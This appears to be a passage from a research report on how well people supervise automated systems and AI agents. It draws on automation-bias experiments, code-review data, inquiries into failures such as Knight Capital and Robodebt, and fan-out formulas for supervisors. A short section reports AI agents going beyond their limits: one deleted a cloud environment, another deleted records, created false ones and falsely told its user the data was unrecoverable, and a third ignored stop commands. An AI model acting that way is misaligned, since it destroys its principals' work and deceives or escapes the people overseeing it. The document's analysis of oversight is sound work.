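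Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this trade-off applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not significantly change the operators' routine performance, and it improved their awareness of the plant.

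In these five experiments, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no significant difference three times. These mixed results are a good reason not to apply the average from student experiments to a control room. But they are weak evidence of whether skilled people cope when automation breaks down, because only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, includes results for how well they did the main task by hand afterwards. The effect was not significant, which could mean that the controllers coped or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

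### Wrong advice and lost practice in medicine

Doctors are an important test because they have years of training and strong reasons to be careful. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had taken a course in using AI, and asked them to diagnose each case with advice from a language model. Half received the model's ordinary advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%.

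If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. But the other physicians received correct advice on those cases, and no group worked without AI, so some of the physicians who received wrong advice might have done equally badly with no advice at all. The trial therefore shows that physicians failed to correct many of the errors, but not how much the errors misled them. Written cases also omit signs that might alert a doctor at work, such as a patient who looks much sicker than the diagnosis implies.

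A different danger is that people lose skills while the machine is working well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies performed without AI on 1,443 patients before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

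This is stronger evidence of lost skill than self-reports or essay-writing experiments, because it measures what experienced professionals found in real patients. But it is an observational comparison of two periods, and in the second the patients may have been different or the doctors busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years, so the doctors may have changed how they looked at the screen without losing the ability to find adenomas. In that case, a reminder or a few sessions without AI might restore their performance, whereas they would need more practice if the skill itself had decayed.

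The study also measured doctors working alone rather than supervising AI, so its findings apply most directly when a system is unavailable or an organisation withdraws it. A refund clerk would be in the same position if their AI agent went offline for a day.

### Code review under a doubled load

Software companies keep years of records of ordinary work, so researchers can study reviewers outside an experiment. He and colleagues studied 802 developers at the company that set out to double its output. Among the 564 who had been active for at least three months, the average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because other things at the company also changed, He and colleagues prefer a lower estimate of 1.46 times for the gain from using AI.

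Reviewers had twice the load and commented on a smaller share of pull requests, but they did not give AI's changes less attention than others. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size. The AI-labelled changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, when a change is added to the shared code. Reviewers may therefore have had less time for every change but been more careful with AI's.

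Evidence from studies of public software projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with those from people. Pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments on average than people's did, yet projects merged all five agents' work faster. The additional comments could mean closer human scrutiny, but only if the count excludes automated ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

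*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost no changes without review in any month, whether they came from people or agents. Projects that did skip reviews seemed to choose which of the agents' changes to skip. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of changes that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type.

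This looks like the targeted review that would let the refund firm manage with 12 reviewers. It works only if the projects are right about which changes are safe. Missing a faulty test is a particular problem because the test can let later errors through automatically.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports much less scrutiny of work that people did with AI. Projects closed most of these pull requests without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did. For work done without AI, contributors who owned none of the code waited longer. The results may differ from those of *3100 Opinions* partly because that study calculates a rate for each project before combining the rates, which stops the largest projects from dominating.

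*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that review by operators of agent fleets fell from about 50% to below 30%. When the analysis followed a constant set of active projects, review fell only to about 40%. About half of the apparent decline may therefore come from changes in which projects were active, rather than from people reviewing less in the same projects.

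### What flat error rates can hide

At the same company, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes they reversed did not rise. These figures are reassuring but only weak evidence that review worked as well as before.

The merge rate is the less useful of the two because it can be high whether a reviewer approves everything or carefully reviews excellent code. Its small fall is also hard to interpret. The share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, which could mean that reviewers rejected more bad changes or that developers abandoned more of the drafts that AI had made easy to produce.

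Reversals are more informative because they happen after review. Suppose a fraction *d* of proposed changes are defective, reviewers catch a fraction *c* of these, and developers later notice and reverse a fraction *n* of the defects that got through. As a share of proposed changes, reversals are then

*d*(1 − *c*)*n*

Very different situations can give the same result:

| Situation | Defective changes | Reviewers catch | Developers later reverse | Reversal rate | Defects left in the code |
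|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4% | 60% | 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Better code, weaker review | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer defects noticed | 4% | 20% | 25% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

These numbers are invented. In the second row, the reviewers' catch rate has fallen by two-thirds without any harm, because the code has improved. In the third row, three times as many defects stay in the code. This could happen if people who no longer read each other's changes are also slower to recognise where a fault came from.

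The flat reversal rate does rule out some possibilities. If the catch rate had fallen from 60% to 20% and nothing else had changed, the reversal rate would have doubled to 1.6%, which He and colleagues should have been able to detect. Review could have become much worse only if something else had also changed, such as the quality of the code or the time it takes to discover a fault.

A constant reversal rate can also hide a growing amount of repair work, because 3.1 times as many pull requests then means 3.1 times as many reversals. To find out whether reviewers had become worse at catching errors, senior engineers could review a random sample of the pull requests again without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

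### Tests of remedies

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before relying on AI. They assigned 199 people to different designs. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

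The remedy had two drawbacks. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. An employer could insist on an unpopular design, but a software vendor whose customers can switch to a competitor has less reason to offer one. The refund firm might also prefer a short wait, or a suggestion on request, to having clerks settle every claim themselves first, which is slower.

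The 1993 simulator experiment suggests another remedy: varying the machine's reliability so that people don't settle into trusting it. A firm wouldn't periodically make its refund agent worse on purpose, but it could get some of the same effect by planting known errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert.

Suppose a clerk checks 120 claims a day, of which 3% contain errors, and catches 60% of those errors. To raise the share with errors to 10%, the firm would have to replace about nine of the claims with ones containing planted errors. She would then check only 111 real claims, so she would have to catch more than about 65% of the real errors to catch more of them than before. A trial could settle whether she does by comparing catch rates on real errors, not planted ones. Somebody else would have to check the same claims again to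 find the real errors.

The firm could also give reviewers fewer competing tasks. This has good experimental support, because participants noticed failures well when monitoring was their only job. It is expensive for a software company, whose reviewers are mostly developers with their own code to write, but cheaper for a refund firm that already employs full-time reviewers.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

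The experiments apply best to other settings as evidence of where errors occur. Students, recruiters, radiologists and physicians all made mistakes that followed the machine's, even when they had other evidence. A firm that introduces machine recommendations should therefore not assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as they did when they worked alone.

The size of the effect is much less likely to transfer. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, while the refund clerk has about three minutes for each claim. The students' instruments were always right, but the clerk's tracking record may be wrong, so she has less reason to overrule the agent when the two conflict. The students also had little to lose, as did the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let through most of the dangerous commands.

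Errors can be harder to notice at work in other ways. The students' aid failed 12 times in just over an hour, whereas a grid analyst might wait months for a serious error. If people come to trust a machine after long periods without trouble, short experiments will underestimate the problem. But people at work also have time to learn where a system tends to go wrong, especially if somebody tells them which of their approvals were mistakes.

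In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partially automated driving as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself, but others did not. Some also found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

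These differences can change a staffing decision. Skitka's students resisted wrong advice only about 35% of the time. If refund clerks did no better, the firm would need about 80 reviewers instead of 47 to reach its 98% target under random review. The firm can't learn which of these numbers to use from experiments on students or pilots, so it has to measure its own clerks on its own claims.

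## Whether organisations detect and stop failures in time

An error that a reviewer misses may do little harm if somebody notices the consequences and stops the system soon enough. Official inquiries into past failures are among the best records of how long this takes and what delays it. In some of these failures, the damage grew faster than people could decide what to do. In others, supervisors didn't know what was happening, had more cases than they could handle, or worked for an organisation with little reason to stop the system.

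Most well-documented failures involve ordinary software that followed fixed instructions. They are still relevant to AI agents because the people in charge had to notice that an automated system was going wrong, find out why and turn it off.

### Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. According to the US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight let an automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market without approval. The router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

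In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never tested the old code again. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. When orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept trading without a limit.

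The router made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error in the old code. Anyone who read the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

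Knight's senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit for each account, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running the old code too.

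Deciding seems to have taken longer than detecting or stopping, the other two delays in the stopping-time bound. Disconnecting the router would have left genuine orders unfilled, so technicians with no instructions had some reason to look for the fault first. With a rule agreed in advance, they would not have had to make that choice.

Better still, the software could have stopped automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in about a second, too quickly for anyone to react.

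Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied the US market access rule. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. NYU School of Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

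### Facebook's lost access

Facebook had difficulty getting back into its system after a failure on 4 October 2021. An engineer ran a routine maintenance command meant to assess the capacity of the network between the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. Facebook (2021) said the next day that an automated audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

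A second safeguard then made matters worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer requests from the rest of the internet for the company's addresses. A site that can't reach the data centres stops advertising itself, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but every site lost its connection at once, so they all withdrew. Nobody outside could then find Facebook's servers, even though they still worked.

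Engineers noticed this easily and had the authority to fix it. But they normally reached the data centres over the network that had failed, and their emergency connection was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on the missing addresses. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

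Facebook thought the strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. It had never practised losing the whole network, but it said its regular drills, in which it deliberately takes a service or data centre offline, helped engineers restore services without causing new crashes.

An outsider can't judge how avoidable the bug was. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, the company declined to add anything to its published account. Even so, the outage suggests checking whether the tools for stopping a system would still work if the system failed, which any firm can do. If the refund firm can disable its agent only through the vendor's dashboard, it should find out what happens when the vendor is offline.

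### Operators without alarms

On 14 August 2003, operators at the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy didn't know that their alarm software had stopped working. The software only alerted them to changes on the grid and made no decisions, but they relied on it because nobody can watch every line and power plant at once.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute:

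| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software freezes. |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals begin to fail, and an automatic message alerts the computer staff. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one. |
| 15:05 | A major power line touches a tree and disconnects. |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it. |
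| 15:32 | A second major line disconnects. |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnects. |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working. |

For 88 minutes, people in the same company knew different parts of the explanation. The computer staff knew that servers had failed but didn't tell the operators. The alarms were still frozen after the restart. The computer staff checked that the server's programs were running but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.

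Better communication within FirstEnergy would have shortened the delay but not removed it. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report on the failure, notes that nothing regularly tested the alarm software. The computer staff therefore could not have known about the alarm failure during at least the first 40 minutes.

Operators also received calls from neighbouring utilities, a nuclear plant and the regional grid coordinator, but discounted the warnings because their own screens showed nothing wrong. When one neighbouring utility reported the first brief disconnection, an operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The students in Skitka's study made similar omission errors, missing events that their automated aid did not flag.

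The regional coordinator was supposed to be a backup, but its software showed the first line failure only as a change in some switches. Its operators did not learn that the line had failed until they read the logs that evening.

By the time the computer staff heard about the alarms, the best repair was a full restart of the control system. That would have been a much easier decision an hour earlier, but the grid was now precarious and a restart would have left the operators with even less information. After discussing it with the computer staff, the operators decided against it.

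The blackout left 50 million people without power. The US energy secretary called it "largely preventable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The alarms were only part of the cause. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines, and all three lines failed while carrying less power than they were rated for.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, an alarm system can report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not set up to do so. Bainbridge had suggested "alarms on alarms" twenty years earlier. The refund firm could test its monitoring in a similar way by having software submit a claim every hour that should raise an alarm. If no alarm follows, the software would notify someone who doesn't depend on it.

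### Southwest's backlog

In December 2022, staff at Southwest Airlines knew things were going wrong but had more problems than they could fix. A winter storm forced the airline to cancel nearly all its flights at its two largest airports, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Crews normally fly three-day assignments around the country, so each cancelled departure also left later flights without a crew.

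Software matched crews to flights, and human schedulers updated it with the crews' locations. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, testified in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the software never stopped working, but cancellations came faster than schedulers could update the assignments. Without current assignments, the software couldn't find crews for the uncovered flights, so schedulers had to do more by hand and fell further behind.

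As a result, pilots waited on the phone for hours to tell schedulers where they were, and the airline flew 517 empty planes to get aircraft and crews to the right places, according to the president of the pilots' union (Murray, 2023, also in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). A message to one cockpit, which ABC 17 News quotes from the union's evidence, asked the pilots to confirm who was operating their flight.

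The storm had become a crew-scheduling crisis by 24 December. On 26 December, managers decided to cancel two-thirds of the flights for the next three days, and on the 30th the airline returned to its full schedule. A simple queue calculation suggests that this was necessary, though it was a painful choice because some of the cancelled flights might still have flown. If schedulers can handle 300 changes an hour and 400 arrive, they have a backlog of 4,800 after two days. Reducing arrivals to 300 an hour would only stop the backlog from growing, while reducing them by two-thirds, to about 133, would let the schedulers clear it in 29 hours.

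Supporters of a limit on delegation could cite this case as support for their approach, because the airline recovered only after it reduced its activity to what people could supervise. A refund firm could do the same by delaying new claims, though customers would be unhappy. An electricity company doesn't have that option, because its customers can't all wait for power.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and over two million stranded passengers. The penalty was in addition to more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. The airline had to pay only $35 million of the $140 million to the Treasury, because the department credited it for compensation to past and future passengers. Murray cites an estimate that the airline lost $820 million in total.

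The union and the airline disagree about whether Southwest should have expected this. The union had criticised Southwest's scheduling systems for years, and Murray said on a podcast seven weeks earlier that the airline was one thunderstorm away from a complete meltdown. He later said that other airlines had used the same crew software in the same storm without trouble, and he blamed underinvestment. Watterson put more weight on the severity of the storm but admitted that the airline wasn't prepared enough for winter. Both sides had a stake in the explanation, since the union bargains with the airline and the airline was defending its record. The government closed its inquiry into unrealistic scheduling without a finding.

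### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years, so speed does not explain why nobody stopped it. The government began it in 2015 as a budget measure to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" in a way that was neither accurate nor lawful.

Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. If the system compares this with the zero income she truthfully reported while on benefits, she appears to have been overpaid.

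The scheme had started with a small pilot. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Checking each case properly would have required far more staff, but officials could have learned that the method was wrong without reading every case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries, yet the scheme continued until 2019.

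A successful appeal can correct one person's debt without changing the method used for everyone else. Ministers and senior officials had the power to end the scheme, but the debts fell on other people and the recovered money helped the budget. Not everyone in charge necessarily knew the scheme was unlawful, but they had less reason to find out than a company losing $10 million a minute has to find its mistake.

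*Fearful and forceless*, an opinion article by Jones, puts Robodebt's unlawful debts at 1.73 billion Australian dollars against 433,000 people, or about $4,000 each. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) says the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The harm was not only financial. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

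In November 2026 an Australian research organisation, the Centre for Public Integrity, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, describes the centre's main example, a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, the human assessors have the information to notice this, but they aren't allowed to correct it.

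A bill before the Australian parliament would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the decision and allow a review. This would help people who don't know why they were refused. But Robodebt continued even after people challenged their debts and won, so someone would also need the power to suspend a method after enough successful challenges.

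### Cigna's denials

The reports about the US health insurer Cigna are harder to classify. Its doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, a rate at which one doctor could deny 3,000 claims an hour. The refund firm's clerks spend about three minutes on each claim, or 150 times as long.

The doctors seem to have had too many claims to review, and hiring more would have allowed more time for each one. But an insurer has little incentive to hire them, because it saves money whenever a patient gives up on disputing a wrong denial. According to Stanford Law School, patients received a vaguely worded letter and then faced an appeals process that required additional review before they could dispute the decision. A firm in this position could have ample capacity for supervision and still not use it.

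Cigna disputes this account. It has said that the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that its doctors review claims after treatment, so the process doesn't deny anyone care. If so, the harm from an error is a bill instead of a missed treatment. Low-cost claims also justify less review than expensive ones, although it is difficult to see what a doctor could check in 1.2 seconds. The average review time alone doesn't show how many denials were wrong, and no official inquiry comparable to the Robodebt commission has set out the evidence.

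### AI agents

The public record on AI agents is much thinner than the record on Knight or FirstEnergy. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay based largely on press reports, describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon had told engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool caused the outage when it responded to a problem by deleting and recreating a cloud environment.

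Amazon instead blamed an engineer's misconfigured access permissions, said the same thing could have happened with any tool, and described the outage as limited to one service in one region. The two accounts are compatible, because the engineer's permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out.

Huang also describes an investor who was building software with a Replit agent. He wrote his restrictions in capital letters, and the agent performed well enough for eight days. On the ninth, it deleted 1,206 records about executives and created 4,000 false user records. When he asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him he couldn't. FirstEnergy's operators had been misled by a lack of warnings, whereas this investor got a false answer from the system that had caused the damage. A separate backup or log would have been a better place to check.

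A researcher at Meta asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent lost track of that instruction and began deleting messages. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she shut down the program. The agent received her commands as more text to interpret, so a reliable stop has to work from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its access to the mailbox.

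According to Huang, these failures happened because people authorise a task while the agent decides on individual operations, and the harm comes from what those operations lead to. A person can approve 47 reasonable steps without approving their combined result. Huang's explanation fits the Replit case better than the case of the deleted emails, where deleting even one email broke the researcher's instruction.

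Organisations discover other failures only later. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Detection took between 44 and 74 of those days, so faster reporting rules could have shortened only the remaining 10 to 40.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

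Each case had several causes, but the main obstacle to stopping the failure differed:

| Failure | How long it lasted | Main obstacle | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | Speed | An automatic limit on orders |
| Facebook | About six hours | Speed, then lost access | A separate way into the network |
| FirstEnergy's alarms | 88 minutes before an operator reported the fault | Information | Regular tests of the alarms |
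| Southwest | About two days before managers cut the schedule | Volume | Cancelling flights earlier |
| Robodebt | More than four years | Incentive | An outside body able to suspend the scheme |
| Cigna | Not established | Volume, incentive or both | Independent checks of a sample of denials |

The last column involves judgement, since reading the emails could have saved Knight as surely as an automatic limit. But the distinctions prevent some expensive mistakes. Extra reviewers would have done little to help Knight once trading began, and faster software would not have stopped Robodebt. An organisation that responds to every failure by adding a human approver will often address the wrong problem.

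None of the four views fits all the cases. A limit on activity suits Southwest. FirstEnergy's operators needed better information about the system they were supervising, as advocates of effective human oversight recommend. Knight is good evidence for automated checks, but Facebook shows that these checks can have bugs too. Knight and Southwest both failed despite strong financial reasons to avoid failure, which counts against relying on existing accountability, though both changed their systems afterwards.

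### Earlier warnings and hidden successes

Several of these organisations had already experienced a smaller failure. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, although not in the same way. In October 2021 thunderstorms left Southwest unable to manage its crews, which the union said led to 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million.

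A small failure can signal a higher risk of disaster even though disaster rarely follows. Inquiries start from disasters and look backwards, so they rarely examine organisations that had a small failure and nothing worse. Suppose one firm in 1,000 has a disaster in a given year, and 80% of those firms had a similar small failure the year before. If 20% of the other firms also had one, only about one in 250 of the firms with a small failure will have a disaster. That is four times the ordinary risk, but a manager who ignores the warning will nearly always avoid a disaster anyway.

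The same selection leaves out cases of good supervision. If a clerk notices a faulty update and switches the agent off after three minutes, no commission investigates. The investigated cases therefore can't establish what share of failures organisations stop in time, or whether they do worse with AI agents than with older software. Estimating that share would require records of the faults people caught as well as those they missed.

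A firm can still learn from a small failure how to prevent similar ones, not just an exact repeat. After the 2011 loss, Knight changed the system that had used the test data and added a check to its recovery procedures. The SEC criticised it for not asking more broadly whether it could block erroneous orders from any system. If the refund agent pays the same claim twice because a customer wrote in from two addresses, the firm would do better to have the payment software reject any second refund for the same order than to teach the agent to recognise that customer.

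## How aviation, remote operation and trading rules limit activity to what can be supervised

Southwest's managers cut the airline's schedule only after its crew schedulers had fallen far behind. Air traffic managers act earlier, estimating how many flights controllers can handle and keeping the rest on the ground. Rules for drones and automated trading also limit activity in advance, though they depend less on measuring the supervisor's workload.

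### How many flights a controller can handle

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors, each with a small team of controllers who keep its aircraft apart. A sector's capacity is the amount of traffic its team can handle safely. SKYbrary's *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* (2025) lists three ways to express it: the number of aircraft entering, the time the radio channel is busy, and the controllers' workload.

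EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic flow across Europe, calculates an airspace sector's capacity from the controller's workload. In the method Russo describes in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a simulator runs a day's traffic through the sector. Each event, such as an aircraft's first radio call or a request to descend, creates tasks for the controller, and each task takes a certain time. The sector reaches capacity when these tasks fill 42 minutes of an hour, or 70%. The other 30% is for general monitoring of the radar screen and for recovery, which the simulator can't represent as separate events. At least two working controllers from each unit help make the simulated tasks and procedures realistic.

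ICAO's *The need for ATFM*, a presentation from the United Nations' aviation agency, includes the result for one sector. For *n* flights, the controller's workload as a percentage of her time is about

0.0163*n*² + 1.1526*n*

The controller's workload reaches 70% at about 39 flights. Doubling the traffic from 20 flights to 40 more than doubles the workload, from about 30% to 72%, probably because any two aircraft can come into conflict, and 20 flights make 190 pairs while 40 make 780. A refund clerk's workload should grow more steadily, since one claim usually doesn't make another harder to check. The work of supervising AI agents that edit the same files or buy from the same suppliers could grow more like the controller's.

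EUROCONTROL set the 70% threshold by adjusting its early models alongside simulations with real controllers. The threshold is therefore a well-tested working rule for air traffic, but other jobs may need a different one. If the refund firm adopted it, each reviewer would check 84 claims a day instead of 120, and the firm would need 67 reviewers instead of 47.

### Holding flights on the ground

European rules require flow measures to keep demand from exceeding the capacity that controllers have declared, according to *Air traffic flow management (ATFM)* by BULATSA, Bulgaria's air traffic service. If a forecast shows too many flights, managers can reroute some of them or open another sector, which divides the same airspace between more controllers. LVNL's *ENR 1.9* (2024), an official notice from the Dutch air traffic service, states that managers restrict traffic and issue take-off times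 only when they have no other option. Software called the Computer Assisted Slot Allocation system allocates these times, according to EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025).

Suppose 50 evenly spaced flights plan to enter a sector between 10:00 and 11:00, and the sector can take 39 an hour. If each flight gets the next free place, the last one enters about 17 minutes late, and eleven flights are still waiting at 11:00. If only 30 an hour plan to enter after that, the queue shrinks by nine an hour and takes another 73 minutes to clear. The delayed flights wait at the airport, where they are safe and use little fuel. Passengers are late, but the controllers never have more aircraft than they can handle. This works because airlines file their plans in advance, so managers can see the excess before the flights take off.

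The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a softer limit. Its *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* describes a number for each sector that triggers an alert when predicted traffic exceeds it. The alert does not stop flights. Traffic managers analyse the problem, usually one and a half to two and a half hours ahead, and recommend what to do. The number's starting value comes from a workload model, and managers can change it for bad weather or broken navigation equipment. They log the most serious alerts and keep the records for 45 days. If the same sector keeps triggering alerts, they must look for a lasting remedy, such as redrawing its boundaries, and refer the problem to a higher office if they can't solve it.

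An alert can also use the wrong measure. *Rethinking the Alert System for 15-Minute Intervals* (2014) reports that traffic managers criticized the US system for judging each 15-minute interval by its busiest minute. With an alert value of 15, a sector with 16 aircraft for one minute and 10 for the other 14 minutes would trigger an alert, but a sector with 15 aircraft throughout would not, even though its controllers would probably have much more to do.

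### The fan-out formula

Researchers in robotics have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then

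fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If a delivery robot can run for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can oversee 20/2 + 1 = 11 robots, because she can help ten others while the first works unattended.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat this as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot can wait long enough for the operator to attend to the others. One robot that needs frequent attention can therefore make a team unmanageable. For example, an operator who takes 20 minutes to attend to ten of these delivery robots can't get through them all before an eleventh, which can run alone for only five minutes, needs her attention.

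If each robot needs two minutes of help in every 22, one operator can manage 11 robots without delays only if they need help in perfect rotation, which would keep the operator busy all the time. In practice, robots sometimes need help at the same time. In a standard queueing model where the time a robot works alone and the time it takes to help it vary randomly around the same averages, a robot in a team of 11 waits an average of 4.3 minutes for the operator to start helping, compared with about 1.7 minutes in a team of seven.

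Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time (*WT*) to the formula:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With an average wait of three minutes, the example gives 20/5 + 1 = 5 robots instead of 11. The wait includes time in the queue and time before the operator notices that a machine needs attention.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. The participants had to replan missions when something unexpected happened, with varying amounts of help from the computer. A problem waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator failed to notice it. Including the delays reduced the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67%. A similar reduction would lower the number of delivery robots from 11 to about four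 to seven.

The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators still failed to notice problems under this arrangement, which resembles letting an AI agent act unless somebody objects. The largest reduction came from a version in which the computer predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the experiment is a good reason to test a supervision tool with people before relying on it to increase their caseload.

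### Why the estimates disagree

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that the simple formula is too generous. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper distinguishes between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. If a robot can run for 20 minutes but its operator checks it after 10, she can handle 6 robots instead of 11. If she waits 30 minutes, the robot performs badly for the last 10.

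By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found in its mathematical analysis and simulations that the largest team a person could manage was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate.

Part of the disagreement between the studies may come from different definitions of "manageable." In the queueing model, going from 11 robots to 15 increases the average number working at any moment from 8.4 to 9.6, but it also lengthens the average wait from 4.3 minutes to 9.1. The larger team is better if the robots are mowing lawns and can safely stand idle, but worse if they are drones with limited batteries. So a firm can't calculate a safe number of AI agents per supervisor until it knows what happens when an agent has to wait.

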